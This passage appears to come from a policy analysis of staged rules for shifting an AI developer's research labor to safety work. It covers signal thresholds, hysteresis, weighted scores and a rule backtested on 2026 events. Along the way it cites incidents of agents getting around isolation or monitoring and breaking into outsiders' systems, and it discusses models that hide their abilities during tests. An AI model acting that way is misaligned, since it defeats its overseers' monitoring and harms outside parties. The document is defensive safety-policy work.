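| 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve levels, mostly falling | 51.0% |

The 5% row is the full-speed baseline, in which customers lose nothing. Its 75% figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment, so only the comparison between rows is of much use. Switching once achieves most of what using twelve levels does. But the best schedules start high and then fall, because early safety knowledge protects everything that comes later and customers lose less while models are weaker. This suggests that a developer shouldn't spend months climbing to the full share once a trigger fires.

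The result depends on an assumption that Greenblatt would probably reject. In Gan's baseline, stronger models make capability research ten times as fast for the same compute but don't make safety research more productive. The order would reverse only if safety productivity rose at least threefold over the period, and even that might not be enough.

Gan's companion paper considers the most concentrated case, in which all compute goes to safety before development resumes. Since compute doubles every six months in the model, a lab that starts a year late can follow its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. At Gan's central estimate of safety productivity, devoting all compute to safety for 7.5 months would keep monthly risk within a limit of about 1%, but would reduce customer services by 4.1% over five years. The lab would also need a lead over rivals large enough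 to survive the delay.

### What a ramp does better

A ramp starts before anyone is sure that the danger is near. In the example with a steady rise, the ramp has moved 175 units of labor to safety by the time a step at 2.0 would fire. The developer also learns which safety projects can absorb more agents while a mistake still wastes only a few units of labor.

Gradual growth also suits teams, since new supervisors need time to learn the work. If safety progress grows with the square root of labor, the ramp yields about 8% more progress than a step at 1.5 that uses the same total labor. Choosing the right threshold yields a larger gain.

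Bank regulators already use a ramp. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out how much extra capital banks should hold when lending grows too fast. The signal is the gap between private credit, as a percentage of GDP, and its long-term trend. Up to a gap of 2 percentage points, the guide calls for no extra capital. From there it rises in a straight line to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points. The Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* gives the formula for the sloping part:

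buffer = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

A gap of 6 points therefore calls for a buffer of 1.25%. Regulators announce increases up to 12 months ahead so that banks can prepare, but cuts take effect immediately. Banks build the buffer in good times and use it up in a crisis. A developer needs the extra safety labor most as the danger approaches, so its timing should be nearly the opposite, with the share raised quickly and lowered slowly.

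The banking ramp also shows how a formula can come to be treated as advice. The Basel Committee warned that the gap can mislead, for instance when it widens only because GDP has fallen, and told regulators to use judgment. Döme and Sigmund find in *From Official Guidelines to Practice* that European authorities haven't followed the guide in setting their buffers. This broke no rule, since the guide was only a starting point, but a developer that describes its ramp as guidance should expect its managers to depart from it too.

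### When moving labor is expensive

Moving labor in either direction takes time and disrupts work. Agents can switch to a new project in minutes if the compute and tools are ready. The people who direct them take longer, and they leave half-finished work that somebody else has to learn.

If every unit of labor loses a month of work when it moves, a 35-point rise loses 35 units of work under either rule. The step loses them all at once, and the ramp spreads the loss over ten months. The ramp loses more than the step if each reorganization also disrupts a fixed amount of work. If that amount is 10 units, the step loses 10 more units and the ramp's ten monthly moves lose 100 more, which is over half of the 175 units the ramp provides before the speedup reaches 2.0.

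A few medium-sized steps avoid most of this problem. The developer might raise the share to 15% at a speedup of 1.3, 25% at 1.6 and 40% at 2.0. A reported speedup of 1.89 would give a share of 25%, which is below the ramp's 36% but well above the 5% under a single jump. Crossing any one threshold would change the share by at most 15 percentage points, and an auditor would have only three dates to check. This seems best for most developers, unless they can move labor so easily that a ramp would cause little disruption.

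### A lower value for ending the shift

Noise greatly increases the work lost to switching. Suppose the step is at 2.0 and the monthly readings alternate between 1.95 and 2.05. The developer would then move 35 units of labor back and forth every month. If each move loses a month of work, those 35 units produce nothing.

Hysteresis uses one value to start the shift and a lower one to end it, which prevents repeated switching when the signal hovers near the threshold. A thermostat similarly turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't switch every few seconds. The developer might start the shift when the signal reaches 2.0 and end it only when the signal falls below 1.7. Between the two values, the share of labor going to safety stays where it was. With a gradual rise, the share could follow the signal up immediately but come down only after the signal had fallen by some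 minimum amount.

The gap should depend on how noisy the readings are. Suppose the true speedup stays at 2.0 and each monthly reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| The shift ends below | Chance that one reading ends it | Chance that it ends by mistake within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | Over 99% |
| 1.9 | 16% | 87% |
| 1.8 | 2.3% | 24% |
| 1.7 | 0.1% | 1.6% |

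Requiring two low readings in a row helps as much as a wider gap. With a release value of 1.8, it cuts the yearly chance of a mistake from 24% to under 1%, and it delays a justified release by only a month. But hysteresis does not correct a steady bias, so a developer that always underreports by 10% will still start the shift late and end it early.

If the signal is the pace of AI progress, the gap also has to allow for the slowdown that the shift itself causes. Moving 35 units of labor to safety cuts capability labor from 95 to 60. If progress grows with the square root of labor, the pace falls by about 20%, so a reading of 2.0 drops to about 1.6 even though nothing has become safer. A release value of 1.7 would end the shift as soon as it began to slow capability research, so the developer would need one nearer 1.5.

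Hysteresis makes a false alarm last longer. If the true speedup is 1.85 and one high reading starts the shift, the developer may wait more than a year for a reading below 1.7. A review with fresh measurements after six months would limit the delay.

A falling signal may also be the wrong reason to end a shift. The Basel Committee found that unusually high property and share prices tend to return toward their trend well before banks get into trouble, so a buffer tied to them would shrink too early. Other signals, such as a model's ability to break out of a sandbox, hardly fall at all. A shift triggered by a capability milestone therefore needs a release condition based on the safety work itself, like the exit criteria Anthropic set for the engineers it moved to security in April.

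## Combining several signals in one rule

Each of the five signals misses some dangers, so a developer may want a rule that uses more than one. Suppose two signals each catch 70% of real dangers in time, each gives a false alarm 10% of the time when no danger is near, and their errors are unrelated. A rule that shifts labor when either signal is triggered catches 91% of dangers (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) and gives false alarms 19% of the time. A rule that requires both signals catches 49% and gives false alarms 1% of the time.

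The same arithmetic works for five signals of equal quality:

| Rule | Dangers caught in time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 70% | 10% |
| Either of two | 91% | 19% |
| Both of two | 49% | 1% |
| Any one of five | 99.8% | 41% |
| Any two of five | 97% | 8% |
| Any three of five | 84% | 0.9% |

Triggering on either signal instead of requiring both catches 42 percentage points more of the dangers and raises the false alarm rate by 18 points. If danger is near 10% of the time, this is worth it when a missed trigger is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If danger is near only 2% of the time, a missed trigger has to be at least 21 times as bad. Triggering on either signal will usually be better for a labor shift, but requiring both might be better for a long pause in development, which does more harm if it is unnecessary.

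Requiring several signals makes more sense when each measures part of the same danger. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes one worrying combination, in which AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-made work also increase. More AI involvement with fewer defects might be fine.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research mixes the two approaches, because either of two routes is enough, but the acceleration route requires all four of its conditions. If Anthropic judged each condition correctly 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, it would recognize a case that met all four only 66% of the time. The other route, models that could replace the whole research staff, probably adds little, because progress would most likely have accelerated well before then.

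### Signals that fail together

The "any two of five" rule catches more than a single signal and raises fewer false alarms, but only if the signals' errors are unrelated. If the two signals in the first example rest on the same tests, they are right or wrong together. The "either" and "both" rules then each catch 70% with 10% false alarms, the same as one signal.

Signals that appear separate can depend on the same evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had saturated by February. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about capability, and so its conclusion about risk, mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. A rule that treated the capability milestone, the staff survey and the risk rating as three separate signals would have relied mainly on the same 16 people for all three.

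| Signal | Main evidence | Most likely to fail together with |
|---|---|---|
| Capability milestones | Test scores and expert testing | Pace of progress, risk estimates |
| Researchers' work | Internal records and staff surveys | Risk estimates |
| Pace of progress | Benchmark scores over time | Capability milestones |
| Risk estimates | Experts' reading of the other signals | All except dates |
| Warning incidents | Monitors and outside victims | Risk estimates, which rise after incidents |
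| Dates | Forecasts | Any signal that very fast progress outruns |

Incidents are the most useful addition to a rule based on tests, because an outside company can notice a break-in regardless of how the model scored. But a model that recognized tests and hid its abilities could also behave well while people were watching, so in the worst case both signals could fail together. When the same developer measures several signals, one manager who wants low numbers can also influence more than one of them.

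If three of the five signals rely on the same evidence and always agree, "any two of five" catches 85% of dangers with 11% false alarms, instead of 97% and 8%. The developer could count those three as one signal and require two of the resulting three. That rule catches 78% of dangers with 3% false alarms, a modest improvement on a single signal.

### Weighted scores

A score can combine signals of different strength. In the first example, a signal is seven times as likely to fire when danger is near as when it isn't (70% against 10%). It is a third as likely to stay silent (30% against 90%). If the chance that danger is near was 5% beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

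| What the two signals do | Chance that danger is near |
|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 0.6% |
| One fires | 11% |
| Both fire, from separate evidence | 72% |
| Both fire, from the same evidence | 27% |

By the earlier formula for false alarms, an 11% chance is enough to justify a shift if a missed trigger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. But that ratio can differ across units of labor. The first researchers and agents to move probably add the most to safety work and set capability research back the least by leaving. If failing to move the last 15 points of labor when needed is only four times as bad as moving them needlessly, the developer should wait for a 20% chance before moving them. This is a reason to shift labor in stages, with a small shift after one uncertain signal and a large one after several together.

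Nobody knows the real equivalents of 70% and 10%, so a developer would have to invent the weights in its score and could later adjust them to get the result it wanted. A score can also mask a strong signal. If incidents are worth at most 20 points and the shift starts at 50, even a serious break-in could not trigger the shift by itself. Counting how many separate kinds of evidence have reached a stated value is cruder, but an auditor can check it in an afternoon.

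### Staged designs in AI policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy was a staged design in which every stage depended on capability. Williams and Freund explain that it paired capability levels with required protections, called AI Safety Levels, and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

In its current policy, Anthropic suggests earlier thresholds with milder requirements, an approach that fits a labor shift well. The share of research tasks that AI leads is too subjective a measure to justify halting development, but it could reasonably justify moving 10% of a developer's labor for six months. Anthropic hasn't added such thresholds, and it gives no example of one.

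The company already monitors its own agents in stages, with inexpensive automated checks covering everything and people reviewing very little. According to Business Today, an automated system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. A sustained rise in that weekly number might also work as an early signal for a labor trigger, provided the monitors themselves hadn't changed.

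The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to write guidelines, which could give every company the same stages. The guidelines would cover the division of resources between kinds of research, "if-then" commitments tied to either a capability or a risk level, and plans for moving researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. Common definitions would make it much easier for one developer to promise a larger shift if its rivals do the same. But a badly chosen test would make every company shift too late. CAISI could reduce that danger by requiring at least two kinds of evidence and letting companies choose some of the tests.

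Government could also provide incident data sooner. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents, including those from internal use, within 72 hours, though they could report only the incidents they had noticed.

### The record of volcano alerts

Volcanologists have used staged alerts for decades. At Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, scientists used five levels, and the upper levels were tied to how soon an eruption might come. Authorities saved thousands of lives by evacuating tens of thousands of people before the main eruption on June 15. Each alert stayed in force for a set period after activity declined, in case the decline was only a lull.

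Other alerts have raised false alarms or missed eruptions. In 1976, authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people for months because of unrest at La Soufrière, while scientists argued in public over the evidence, but no large eruption followed. In 2014, Japan's Mount Ontake was at the lowest of five alert levels when it erupted and left 63 people dead or missing. Small earthquakes had increased about two weeks earlier, but the instruments had shown no clear swelling of the ground, and the Japan Meteorological Agency in effect waited for a second signal before raising the level.

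These cases don't give a success rate, and an AI developer has no equivalent of past eruptions to learn from. But Ontake is a good warning against requiring signals to agree before taking even a small step. Pinatubo shows a limit of staged alerts, because the alert there went from level 3 to level 5 in four days. People can leave a mountainside in that time, but a developer that needs three months to move its researchers would get almost no benefit from the intermediate stages.

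### One staged rule written out

The following rule is an example for the hypothetical developer with 100 units of labor a month. It groups the evidence into three rows so that signals that share errors mostly count once.

| Evidence | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of hacking ability | OpenAI's High level | OpenAI's Critical level |
| Automation and pace | AI leads 10% of research tasks, or progress is 1.5 times as fast as its earlier trend | AI leads 50% of tasks, or progress is twice as fast |
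| Incidents | Agents get around their isolation or monitoring | Agents break into an outsider's systems, or people can't stop them in time |

The safety share starts at 5% and rises in three stages:

- Stage 1, one low value: 15%.
- Stage 2, low values in two rows or a high value in one: 25%.
- Stage 3, high values in two rows, or January 1, 2029, whichever comes first: 40%.

An outside evaluator with full access to the data reads the signals. If it can't rule out within 30 days that a value has been reached, the value counts as reached. The developer can delay a stage only with the evaluator's consent. Risk estimates don't get a row of their own because they draw on the other three signals. Instead, a panel of experts uses the estimates to review the values twice a year.

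After six months at a stage, the share of research labor assigned to safety may fall by one stage if new readings are well below the values that triggered the current stage, or if the teams have met the exit criteria for their safety projects. A few months without incidents are not a reason to lower the share.

A developer with a different starting share would add the same number of percentage points. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in the sample week in July, so if its labor were divided the same way, stage 1 would raise safety's share of labor to about 16%.

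### When each stage would have fired in 2026

| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 5, with the first High rating in cyber | About June, if somebody had measured AI-led work every month |
| 2 | Late May, if staff had reported the agents' unauthorized contact; otherwise July 20 | Late July, when it found the April break-in |
| 3 | August 7, when it couldn't rule out Critical | By mid-September with the 30-day rule; otherwise November 10 |

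At OpenAI, hacking tests and incidents were the first two rows to matter. The incident row had a high value because of the breach of Hugging Face, and the hacking-test row had one because of the doubt about Astra.

Suppose each stage takes three months to carry out. By September 1, when OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the rule would have produced about 40 units of extra safety work, compared with 140 from a single jump to 40% in February. The total would have been about 60 if preparation during stage 1 had cut the later response to one month and stage 2 had been triggered in late May. Caution in the early stages therefore greatly reduced the extra safety work in this case, although it would also have diverted less labor if the shift had proved unnecessary. A developer that considers a first High rating strong evidence should probably start at 25%.

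Anthropic's June date comes from the earlier S-curve drawn through the company's two readings of AI-led work. Anthropic's incident row went straight to the high value in late July. If the company had found the April break-in immediately, stage 2 would have triggered about three months earlier.

When Anthropic would enter stage 3, the last stage, depends almost entirely on who reads the evidence and how sure they have to be. METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's threshold, so an evaluator with the private August report could hardly have ruled out a doubling, and the 30-day rule would have applied by mid-September. Without that rule, stage 3 would not begin until the determination that Zinner found in Anthropic's November 10 filing.

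Public data alone would have led to a different conclusion. The Institute for Progress reports that, as of August, Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speedup, while Anthropic's own figures suggested a new, steeper trend. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in September. The Indian Express reports that METR later estimated it at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval is so wide, the level of certainty a rule requires matters as much as its threshold.

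The rule leaves out staff estimates because they can overstate how much AI speeds up progress. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, while the pace of progress had not quite doubled. The rule also has no separate row for the risk rating, because that would have counted Anthropic's incidents twice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* dates the report to August 14, about two weeks after Anthropic disclosed the incidents, which helped to raise the rating for misalignment.

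This test favors the rule, because its values were chosen with the events of 2026 already known, and nobody can yet say whether the shifts would have been false alarms. The rule does worse on 2024. The pace of Epoch AI's index nearly doubled that April, mostly because of new training methods, and an evaluator couldn't have ruled out a full doubling. The rule would have raised the safety share to 25% when AI did little of the research and had little extra labor to offer. One fix is to count a doubled pace as only a low value unless AI also leads at least 10% of research tasks. With that change, the rule would have triggered stage 1 in 2024, and the dates for 2026 would stay the same.

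Both companies would also have left part of the first table blank. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, and OpenAI publishes no figure for the share of research tasks that AI leads. A developer could exploit such gaps by never measuring the row most likely to reach its high value. To prevent this, the rule could treat any row without a reading for six months as having reached its low value. That might have put OpenAI in stage 2 as early as February.
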